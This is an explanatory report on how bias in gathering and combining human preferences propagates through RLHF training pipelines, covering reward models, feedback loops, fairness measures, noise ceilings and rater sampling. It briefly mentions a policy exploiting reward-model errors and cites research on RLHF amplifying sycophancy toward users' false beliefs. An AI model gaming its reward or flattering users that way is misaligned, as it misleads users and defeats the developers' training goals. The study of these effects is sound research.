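# How bias in collecting and combining human preferences spreads through AI training pipelines

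## Preference-learning pipelines and how a group can end up worse served

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good result, such as a helpful answer to someone who sleeps badly or is panicking about a presentation. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and the makers of other leading language models have since used extensively. In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

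The people whose preferences are used to train a system often don't represent its users, and even a perfectly representative group would disagree among themselves. As a result, the system can serve some groups worse than others without anyone intending it. The group gap is the difference in how well the system serves different groups, on a stated measure. To find the source of a gap, an analyst has to trace people's judgments through several technical steps, any of which can shrink or widen the gap.

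### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the basic recipe into three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, then collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them, then optimises the language model against the reward model's scores. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set this pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third. Current models go through much more training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes what a checker can't score, such as tone, format and what counts as a helpful reply, so a biased preference signal is most likely to show there.

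Preference comparisons come from several sources. Major companies employ teams of full-time annotators, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025), which explores asking end users instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Volunteer projects reach more people but can also be unbalanced. One drew on over 13,000 volunteers and 35 languages, yet English made up half and German another fifth. Lambert notes that in many popular open datasets the judge is now another AI model, so whose preferences count depends on that model and on whoever wrote its instructions.

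The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a judge prefers the first answer. If the first answer scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the comparisons.

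The formula has no term for who is judging, so each answer gets a single score even when people disagree about it.

The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi$. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model from which preference training started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. A larger penalty strength β keeps the policy closer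 to its starting point but limits how much reward it can gain. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this solution to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

After the system is released, its users generate new data. Chatbot platforms ask some users to compare answers and give others feedback buttons, though *DRIFT* (2025) describes such explicit feedback as sparse and biased because most users never give any. Developers now train leading models over many rounds, and if a system's outputs change the data for its next round, the pipeline contains a feedback loop.

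### Four stages and a peer-review assistant

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, gives a chapter to the question of whose preferences such a pipeline learns. That chapter, *Whose?*, divides the work into four stages:

- Elicitation is collecting preference data: choosing whom to ask, what to show them and under what conditions.
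- Learning is fitting a model to the data, which includes assuming something about the form that preferences take.
- Aggregation is combining many people's preferences into one objective.
- Decision is acting on the result, and in particular settling when the system should follow a user's preferences and when it should override them.

These stages are analytical and need not happen in sequence. When a developer pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model, learning and aggregation happen in the same calculation. The framework also has no separate stage for policy optimisation, which matters for language models because optimisation can change a bias substantially.

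The chapter's running example is an AI assistant for peer review at a machine-learning conference with 10,000 submitted papers and 5,000 reviewers. The assistant learns from past reviews how to help reviewers write new ones. Suppose its designers have it learn most from productive reviewers, meaning those who write long, timely reviews. Reviewer A averages 800 words and Reviewer B 400, so A looks twice as thorough. But A is a professor with a light teaching load and B is a postdoc who works 60-hour weeks, so the length of their reviews reflects free time as well as expertise.

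An exercise in the chapter shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 60% of senior reviewers and 60% of junior reviewers are highly expert. Seniors with time to spare write a long review 90% of the time if they are highly expert and 20% of the time if they aren't. For juniors short of time, the figures are 30% and 10%. Overall, 62% of those seniors and 22% of those juniors write long reviews. A designer who samples in proportion to long reviews will therefore hear from the seniors nearly three times as often as from the juniors, even though the two groups are equally expert.

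The later stages make things worse for the same people. A plain Bradley-Terry model assumes that a reviewer's choice between two papers doesn't depend on which other papers are available. That is roughly true for a reviewer with a light load, but not for one who has already reviewed two similar papers this month and doesn't want a third. At the aggregation stage, senior reviewers have written more reviews, so pooling the reviews gives their style more weight (DPO can do this too, less visibly). At the decision stage, the assistant offers everyone suggestions in that style, which senior reviewers find useful but junior reviewers don't.

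### The chain, link by link

The Stanford chapter generalizes this example into a feedback loop. A system queries a group less often, models its preferences less accurately and gives them less weight. The group therefore gets poorer help, so its members disengage and supply less data for the next round, and the cycle repeats from a worse starting point.

This chain is plausible but best treated as a hypothesis. The chapter's growth figures for it are illustrations, not measurements. The chain also combines several claims that could be true or false independently, and each has its own test.

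| Link | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The system asks the group less | Compare the group's share of the judgments with its share of the users |
| With less data, the model fits the group worse | Add judgments from that group only, and see whether error on its unseen choices falls |
| The objective counts the group for less | Hold the data fixed, change the weights and retrain |
| The group gets poorer help | Have its members rate the finished system's answers |
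| Poorer help drives members away | Vary the quality of help at random and count who returns |
| Departures leave less data | Follow the group's share of new training data from one version to the next |

The first three links aren't really a causal sequence. Poor fit doesn't cause low weight, and a group can suffer from either without under-sampling (collecting less data from a group than its share of the people the system serves). If developers sample a minority in exact proportion to its size, it still has less weight in the average than the majority. Its preferences may also have a form that the model can't represent, and more data of the same kind won't remove that misfit. A group that supplies little data may still be well served if its members want what everyone else wants.

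The last two links depend on how the system gets its users and its data. Reviewers whose conference requires them to use the assistant can't leave, however bad it is. If salaried annotators supply the comparisons, losing users doesn't reduce the training data, so the feedback loop doesn't form. The effect could even reverse. *DRIFT* bases its method on the observation that dissatisfied users produce plenty of signal, because they keep rewording requests that went badly. A developer who trains on those signals might get more data from a badly served group, at least until its members give up.

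Researchers have mostly studied the links in this chain separately. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that averaging preferences leaves models systematically worse aligned with minority preference groups. It uses controlled data and fixed preference clusters, changes only the reward-learning step, and leaves what happens after deployment to later work. The best-developed work on users leaving studies systems such as speech recognisers and text autocomplete, which were never trained on comparisons of answers. Evidence for each link therefore does not yet establish the whole chain, because the group that loses out in averaging might not be the group that leaves.

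### Passed on, amplified or growing

People who say that bias "propagates" through a pipeline may mean any of three things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

A training stage may pass on a bias at about the same size or amplify it within a single round of training. A small calculation can show both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if stressful working conditions shifted annotators' choices, for instance toward answers that offer immediate validation. They haven't measured such a shift, and their numbers are illustrative. Suppose a fifth of the judgments come from annotators whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer. On a pair that would otherwise split 50:50, the pooled data would then split 53:47 in favor of that answer. A reward model that fits this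 split exactly scores the validating answer about 0.12 higher.

In the ideal solution to the training objective, a reward lead of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favored answer by $e^{0.12/\beta}$, where β is the penalty strength. When β is 1, the factor is 1.13, and a policy that started at 50:50 ends at 53:47, so the bias has gone through training unchanged. When β is 0.1, the factor is 3.3, and the policy ends at 77:23, even though the annotators and the reward model are the same. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so these figures are not forecasts for any actual system, but they show why an audit of the labels alone can badly underestimate the bias users will see.

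In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and they point out that optimisation pressure can amplify this tendency but doesn't create it. The source must lie in the learned reward. A gap that first becomes visible after optimisation therefore probably has its cause earlier in the pipeline.

The third possibility is a bias that grows across rounds. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call a gap at one moment "representation disparity" and a gap that widens as badly served users leave "disparity amplification". In one of their simulations, a disparity develops even though nobody introduced a bias at the start. A simple classifier serves two groups that begin with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. In every round, users leave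 in proportion to the errors they meet, and the classifier trains again on those who remain. Chance leaves one group slightly smaller, the next classifier slightly favours the other group, and after 500 rounds the data contain almost nobody from the smaller group.

This can happen even if no users leave. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies a setting in which the deployed model's own predictions enter later training data, so a bias can build up over many steps. It, too, distinguishes multi-step amplification from the ordinary kind, in which a trained model exaggerates a bias already present in its data.

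Amplification within a round can occur without growth across rounds, and growth can occur even when the gap in each early round is small. A developer who uses a weak penalty and a fixed panel of paid annotators may produce a large gap that stays the same size from one version to the next. Another developer may start with a gap too small to notice that is multiplied by 1.2 every round, making it about six times as large after ten rounds. These cases differ in their growth factor, the number by which a small difference in group participation is multiplied each round. The difference grows if this factor is above one and fades if it is below one.

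### The order of an analysis

The analyst has to choose which measure to equalise between groups first, because everything later depends on it, including the feedback loop. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that when users leave because of the errors they experience, equalising those errors between groups keeps each group's share of the user base steady, while equalising a different measure that only seems fair lets the shares drift apart over time.

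The next step is to check each stage separately: whom the developer asked, whether the model fits some users worse, how much each judgment counts, and what effect optimising for the resulting reward had. These faults need different repairs. More data fixes under-sampling but doesn't help when the model fits some users poorly, and reweighting (changing how much each judgment counts in training) can't recover opinions that nobody collected.

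Modelling the loop is worthwhile only after the stage checks, because the model uses their results as inputs. It also needs a retention function, which gives the share of users who stay depending on how badly the system serves them. This function is often the hardest input to get, and a guess about it can determine whether the predicted gap grows or fades.

After accounting for the feedback loop, an analyst can work out how much of the gap comes from each stage and how much has built up over earlier rounds. An analyst who divides up the gap before accounting for the loop could blame the current annotators for a shortage that a previous version of the system caused.

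Finally, an analyst can validate the procedure by planting a bias of known size in the data and running the whole procedure on it. If the procedure misses the planted bias or traces it to the wrong stage, its findings about the real gap deserve little trust.

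## Choosing the groups and the gap to measure

An analyst should decide whose outcome counts, which groups to compare and what number to compare them on, and write these choices down, before looking at any results. Different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, and an analyst who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a gap somewhere or make one disappear.

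### Whose outcome counts

A system can affect people who neither rate its answers for training nor use it. In the peer-review example, authors don't use the assistant, but they receive the reviews it helps to write. If it helps a harsh reviewer write harsh reviews faster, the reviewer is satisfied but the author is worse off. Analyses of direct users alone commonly miss this kind of harm, according to the Stanford chapter.

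Raters are the easiest group to study because their judgments are already recorded. But a system that reflects its raters' preferences well can still reflect its users' preferences poorly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with only one answer in each pair drawing on personal memories. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. Automatic judges chose the answers with memories substantially more often than the users did, so an audit that relied on those judges would have overestimated how often users preferred personalised answers.

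A sensible default is to measure outcomes for users and any non-users affected by the results, and to use accuracy on raters' preferences to help diagnose problems.

### Which groups to compare

Groups are usually defined by demographic category, partly because discrimination law uses these categories, but which category matters for preferences has to be measured. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in conversations on topics they chose themselves. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. An audit that split these users only by ethnicity would have missed most of the disagreement.

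The relevant groups may not be demographic. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) sorted raters by descriptions of their values. In one large dataset, two clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping, and when raters were split into four clusters, the clusters had nearly the same demographic makeup. But an analyst who forms clusters from people's ratings and then measures the gap on the same ratings will find one because of how the clusters were formed. The analyst has to measure the gap on judgments not used to form the clusters.

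People also belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, most of them too small to measure, but ignoring combinations is also risky. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested fairness corrections on prediction tasks built from US census data. When a correction narrowed a race or sex gap, results for race-by-sex subgroups worsened on at least one of two measures in 69.9% of cases, but the same pattern appeared 55.0% of the time when the uncorrected model was rerun with a different random seed.

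### When group labels are missing

Many developers don't know which groups their users belong to. They can ask a sample of users, but the answers may be unreliable because people may misreport for fear of disclosure or discrimination, as *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) notes. The law also limits what developers may collect. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, extended the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias. The conditions are strict for high-risk systems. According to the law firm DLA Piper, providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not serve the same purpose.

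Another option is to infer the labels, for instance by guessing ethnicity from surname and address. These guesses tend to be least accurate for small groups, where accuracy matters most. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports that one widely used method scored 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest groups and above 0.9 for all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such errors usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a system satisfies 75% of the majority and 60% of a minority, but 30% of the people labeled as minority really belong to the majority. If these mislabeled people are typical of the majority, the measured minority figure is 64.5%, and a 15-point gap looks like 10.5 points. If they aren't typical, the measured gap can be too small or too large.

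A developer can also measure inequality between individuals and do without groups altogether. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, borrow measures of income inequality for this. They compute the model's error $\mathcal{E}_u$ for each user $u$ and then ask how unevenly the errors fall. Their version of the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{u,u'} |\mathcal{E}_u - \mathcal{E}_{u'}|}{2k^2\,\bar{\mathcal{E}}}$$

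where $k$ is the number of users and $\bar{\mathcal{E}}$ their mean error. It is zero when the model is equally wrong about everyone. The Kuznets ratio divides the total error of the worst-served users, say the worst fifth, by that of the best-served fifth. The Atkinson index has a setting that makes it more sensitive to one end of the distribution.

One of the two tests used joke ratings from 1,000 people who had each rated all 100 jokes, so unequal amounts of data couldn't explain the result. With ordinary scaling of the ratings, the worst-served fifth had nearly five times the error of the best-served fifth. As training went on, the average error fell but the Gini coefficient rose.

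Their other results show how easily these measures can mislead when used alone. A model of how 22 people in Montreal judged street scenes had a Gini coefficient of about 0.01, which is almost perfect equality, but it was right only about half the time, so it was about equally inaccurate for everyone. On the jokes, a different way of scaling the ratings cut the Kuznets ratio from 4.8 to 2.8, while the average error more than tripled. Part of that increase may come from the new scale rather than worse predictions, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

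Individual measures also require knowing which judgments came from the same person. Gowaikar and colleagues list five prominent datasets that don't record this, including WebGPT and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Individual measures can't show whether the badly served people have anything in common, either.

### Measures of the gap

Four measures cover most of what an analyst needs.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
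|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Share of a group's unseen choices in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher | Describes the reward model, not the finished policy |
| Satisfaction or win rate | Share of a group who rate the answers as good, or prefer them to another system's | A win rate depends on the other system |
| Worst-group error | The highest error rate in any group | Chance inflates it when groups are small |
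| Participation | Share of a group's original members who are still active | People also leave for unrelated reasons |

A high win rate can be misleading. If the previous system was terrible for one group, the new one can win most of that group's comparisons and still serve it worse than any other group. How ties are counted also matters. Petrova and colleagues count a tie as half a win. Their participants aged 55 and over declared ties 12.5% of the time, against 9.7% for those under 35, so an analyst who drops ties discards a larger share of the older participants' judgments.

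Even with the measure fixed, a gap can be expressed as a difference or a ratio, and these can move in opposite directions. Suppose an update cuts one group's error rate from 10% to 4% and another's from 20% to 12%. The difference narrows from 10 percentage points to 8, but the second group's error rate goes from twice the first's to three times. The Gini coefficient for one person from each group also rises, from 0.17 to 0.25. If the same results are expressed as accuracy, the ratio shows a narrowing gap instead, with the second group's accuracy rising from 89% of the first group's to 92%. None of these is the single true gap, but reporting both groups' error rates lets readers calculate whichever they need.

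Averages can mislead even more when users can leave. If 90% of 800 users are satisfied and 60% of another 200 are, overall satisfaction is 84%. If 150 of the smaller group then leave, and 55% of the 50 who stay are satisfied, overall satisfaction rises to 88%, although nobody's service has improved. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that the retention model of Hashimoto and colleagues can behave this way, because a shrinking group counts for less in the overall figure.

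Breaking the average down by group doesn't always help. If the 80 dissatisfied members of the smaller group had been the ones to leave, the remaining 120 would all be satisfied, and the group would appear better served than the majority. Keeping the original 200 as the denominator fixes this, because the share who are still there and satisfied is 60%, the same as before.

### Equal accuracy is not equal benefit

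A reward model can predict two groups' choices equally well and still lead to a system that serves one of them worse. One reason is that accuracy weights every mistake equally. Suppose the model predicts 70% of each group's choices correctly, but its mistakes for the first group are on pairs where people rated one response "slightly better", while its mistakes for the second are on pairs where they rated one "much better". The second group is harmed more by those mistakes.

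Accuracy also depends on which answers the test contains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during training a reward model scores only the policy's answers, which may be quite different from those in a benchmark. A reward model could therefore be equally accurate for two groups on the benchmark but differ widely in accuracy between them on the answers that shape the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) offers some evidence that benchmark accuracy is only loosely related to results. It ranked reward models by their accuracy on personal preferences and again by the quality of the results they produced. The correlation between the rankings was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.37 when it guided reinforcement learning. For two comparison benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or below.

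### A ceiling for each group

Unequal accuracy doesn't prove unequal treatment either, because some people's choices are harder to predict than others'. If someone picks differently each time they see the same pair, no model can be right every time. Recommender-system researchers call this limit the "magic barrier", as in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017).

Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again gives an estimate of the limit. Suppose a person picks the first answer with probability $p$ each time, and the second judgment doesn't depend on the first. The two judgments agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A perfect predictor would bet on the likelier choice and be right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Now let $d = |2p-1|$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain choice. Averaged over pairs, the repeat agreement is $A = (1+\mathbb{E}[d^2])/2$ and the best possible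 accuracy is $(1+\mathbb{E}[d])/2$. Because $d$ lies between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is at least $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ and at most its square root, so

$$A \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

The ceiling is at the lower end if people are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and at the upper end if they are equally unsure about every pair.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the data to try this. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%), which puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. For pairs where they had first called one answer much better, agreement was 73.9%, which puts the ceiling between 74% and 85%. The reward model trained on these data reached 72.8% on such pairs, so it may be almost at the ceiling or about 12 points below it. Ten participants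 are too few to tell which, and even the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

Separate ceilings can change how an analyst reads a gap. Suppose a model predicts 75% of one group's choices and 66% of another's, and repeat agreement is 82% in the first group and 68% in the second. The ceilings are then 82–90% and 68–80%, so the model falls short by 7 to 15 points in the first group and 2 to 14 in the second. The raw gap of nine points therefore doesn't show that the model has learned less of what it could about the second group than about the first.

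*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) proves that if one group's outcomes are inherently noisier given the model's inputs, equal error rates require either new information or a model that performs worse than the best possible one.

Some people need to answer the same question more than once because single anonymous choices can't separate noise from real disagreement. A 50:50 split could mean that everyone chooses at random, or that half the group firmly prefers each answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell these cases apart, but that repeats can. If everyone chooses at random, two people disagree half the time, and each person contradicts their own earlier choice half the time. In a firmly divided group, two random members also disagree half the time, but nobody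 contradicts themselves. In the paper's model, subtracting the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which two people disagree gives a direct measure of lasting disagreement, and repeats on a small subset of the data are enough.

This also means the repeat-based ceiling applies only to a model that knows who is judging. A standard reward model gives a response the same score whoever is judging, so it can't beat 50% accuracy on a pair that splits people evenly, however consistent each person is. The gap between those two limits is misfit, which a developer could reduce.

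Noise may not explain most demographic gaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found plenty of inconsistency in two preference datasets. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. But in their analysis, demographic variables explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. If that holds elsewhere, ceilings should be similar across demographic groups and large accuracy gaps need another explanation, though it is still worth comparing the groups' ceilings each time.

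Discarding inconsistent annotators is risky because they may rate differently from the rest. In one of those datasets, the more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Repeated items also don't catch every problem. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "supportive", both will look perfectly reliable.

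If the target is an average rating rather than one person's choice, the ceiling also depends on the number of ratings per item. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated that the highest achievable correlation with people's ratings of street images rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten. A group that gave fewer ratings per item would seem harder to predict even if its members' ratings were as consistent as another group's.

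### How many comparisons each group needs

Suppose a reward model is right about 70% of one group's choices and 65% of another's. An analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and accepts a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't exist. The standard formula for the number of independent comparisons per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.65 \times 0.35\big]}{(0.70-0.65)^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

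Halving the gap to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 5,400. Extra data from the larger group helps only a little. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) notes that the precision of an accuracy gap depends on the number of labels in the smaller group. Even with unlimited data from the group at 70%, the analyst would need about 710 independent comparisons from the group at 65%.

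Comparisons from the same person aren't independent, because a model that misjudges someone's taste will tend to be wrong about them repeatedly. If each rater gives $m$ comparisons and the correlation within a rater is $\rho$, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,680 comparisons from 134 people. At this correlation, a group of fewer than about 69 people would be too small no matter how many comparisons each person gave. The Montreal study collected 19,990 comparisons from 22 people, which would be equivalent to about 430 independent ones if the same correlation applied.

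Small groups in published evaluations often have far too few comparisons. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) had 97 evaluations from people aged 65 to 74 and rightly cautions that their apparently different tastes may be due to chance. With 97 independent comparisons per group, the test above would reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more.

Chance also creates gaps when there are many groups. If ten groups have 100 comparisons each and a model's true accuracy is 70% for every group, sampling error alone would put the best and worst groups about 14 points apart on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the common summary measures, including the gap between best and worst, overstate disparities for this reason. They subtract the variance that sampling error would produce from the variance between groups, and also correct the uncertainty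 estimate. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities, but the corrected one did not.

Which group is worst off can be equally unstable. In Tomar's audit, the worst-off subgroup changed in 58.4% of the baseline comparisons, where only the random seed differed. Researchers who report a worst-off group should also report how likely it is to change in a rerun.

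### Worst group, equal groups or the average

The remaining choice is how to combine the groups' results into a verdict. The example below compares three candidate systems across three groups that make up 80%, 15% and 5% of users. The figures are the percentage of users satisfied.

| System | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | Population average | Equal-group average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
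| X | 90 | 70 | 60 | **85.5** | 73.3 | 60 |
| Y | 84 | 82 | 64 | 82.7 | **76.7** | 64 |
| Z | 78 | 74 | 72 | 77.1 | 74.7 | **72** |

Each standard picks a different system, and more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

The best reason to use the population average is that it counts every user equally, regardless of group, so more people end up satisfied. But it can hide a large loss in a small group. If satisfaction in the smallest group fell by 20 points, the average would fall by only one. The average should be taken over users rather than judgments, because otherwise users who give more judgments count for more.

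Giving each group equal weight makes sense when a group's size is a poor guide to what its members are owed. A group may be small in the data because an earlier version drove its members away, and a developer that promises to support a language owes that support to its speakers even if they are few. However, equal weighting makes each member of the smallest group here count 16 times as much as each member of the largest. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups, since splitting a group in two doubles its total weight relative to the others.

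Gowaikar and colleagues support the worst-group standard by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit those who have least. On this view, extra satisfaction for people who are already well served can't make up for neglecting those who aren't. The case is strongest when people depend on a system and can't go elsewhere. When they can leave, there is also a practical reason for the standard, because poorly served groups may shrink. To address this, Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that trains for the worst case without needing group labels. But the worst-group standard depends on the least reliable number in the analysis. If the worst group scores lowest because its labels are noisy, a developer could put a lot of effort into reducing error that nobody can remove, so the comparison should take each group's ceiling into account.

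Minimising the gap differs from all of these standards because a developer can do it by making the system worse for everyone. Tomar found this with a method that sets separate decision thresholds for each group to equalise error rates. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-off subgroup. The method would have failed a worst-group standard but might have met a target for the gap alone.

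As a compromise, the Stanford chapter suggests maximising overall usefulness, subject to a minimum quality for every group. A minimum of 62% satisfaction leads to system Y, and a minimum of 70% leads to Z. Because the minimum largely determines the choice, the analyst has to justify it by how poor service harms the people who receive it, before seeing which systems would pass.

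## Checking who was asked and what they were offered

After choosing the groups and the measure, an analyst can check the preference data. The developer may have heard too little from some groups, offered answers that leave out what some people want, or collected judgments under conditions that distort them. Each fault can occur without the others, so each needs its own check.

### Shares of people and shares of judgments

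The basic check is to compare each group's share of the users, the raters and the judgments. A group can have the right number of raters and still be under-sampled because its members each make fewer judgments. Suppose people over 55 make up 20% of users and 20% of raters, but give 10 comparisons each while everyone else gives 40. They supply only about 6% of the judgments, even though a table of raters' demographics would show them as proportionately represented.

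The analyst should also check whether a few people supply most of the data. If $s_i$ is rater $i$'s share of the judgments, then $1/\sum_i s_i^2$ gives an effective number of raters, which equals the actual number when everyone contributes equally. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the preferences in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data came from 28 of its 115 raters. If those 28 supplied 80% in equal parts and the others split the rest evenly, the effective number would be about 43. Outsiders can't calculate the true figure because the dataset doesn't record who made each judgment.

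PRISM, a public dataset, does allow such checks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific. Participants first completed a survey about their background and values, then held conversations with language models on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating is linked to the participant's pseudonymous profile. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised models, notes that few datasets have the features this work needs.

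For PRISM, the researchers recruited samples of 300 people in the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Prolific's workers elsewhere are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. The full sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers. Even the two matched samples differed somewhat from the census. PRISM is therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating what the world's users want.

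Kirk and colleagues also tested how much the choice of raters matters. They drew panels at random, let each panel pick its favourite of the 21 models, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. Panels of 100 US men tended to pick worse models for the population than mixed panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better than mixed panels on the population average but left non-white participants worse off, so an auditor who checked only the average would have favoured the all-white panels. The panels only chose between finished models, and training a new model on each panel's ratings might produce larger or smaller effects.

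When raters write their own prompts, leaving out a group also leaves out the questions its members would have asked. Older PRISM participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender than men did.

Quotas can only be relied on to balance the attributes they cover. For Community Alignment, a dataset from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, Zhang and colleagues asked a recruitment firm to match each country's generative AI users. The firm could mostly invite the right mix, but some groups took part at higher rates than others. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the annotation tool and needed help by video call. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. About 77% of the US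 annotators had a degree, and balancing barely changed that figure. An analyst should therefore compare raters with users on some attributes that had no quota.

### When behaviour decides whom the system asks

A system that learns from its own users also selects which users to learn from, often based on their behavior. In the Stanford chapter's peer-review exercise, seniors with spare time write long reviews 62% of the time, while equally expert juniors without spare time do so 22% of the time. Sampling reviewers by length therefore selects those seniors 2.8 times as often as the juniors.

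That ratio compares the two extremes. The exercise also supposes that seniors have enough time on 90% of occasions and juniors on 30%. If the two groups differed only in how often they had enough time, the overall rates would be 58% and 34%, and seniors would hear from the system 1.7 times as often, which is a smaller but still substantial difference.

A short review also means different things in the two groups. Among seniors with time, only 16% of short reviews come from experts, because an expert with time usually writes a long one. Among juniors without time, the figure is 54%. A designer who ignores short reviews to avoid poor reviewers would discard more reviews from experts than from non-experts in the junior group.

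To check for this fault, an analyst needs a measure of expertise that doesn't depend on the behaviour in question, such as a short test. If people with the same test score have different chances of selection depending on their group, the rule is selecting partly on circumstances. The chapter's evidence comes from simulated reviewers, whose behaviour its authors chose. The system learns seniors' preferences well and juniors' badly when reviewers are sampled by productivity, but its accuracy is similar for both when each group is sampled in proportion to its size.

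### Asking the most informative people

Developers can also use active learning, which means choosing the comparisons they expect to learn the most from. In a Bradley-Terry model, a comparison that one option is predicted to win with probability $p$ carries information $p(1-p)$ about the difference between the two scores. This is 0.25 for a predicted even split and 0.09 for a predicted 90:10 split, so active learning favors pairs whose outcome is hard to predict.

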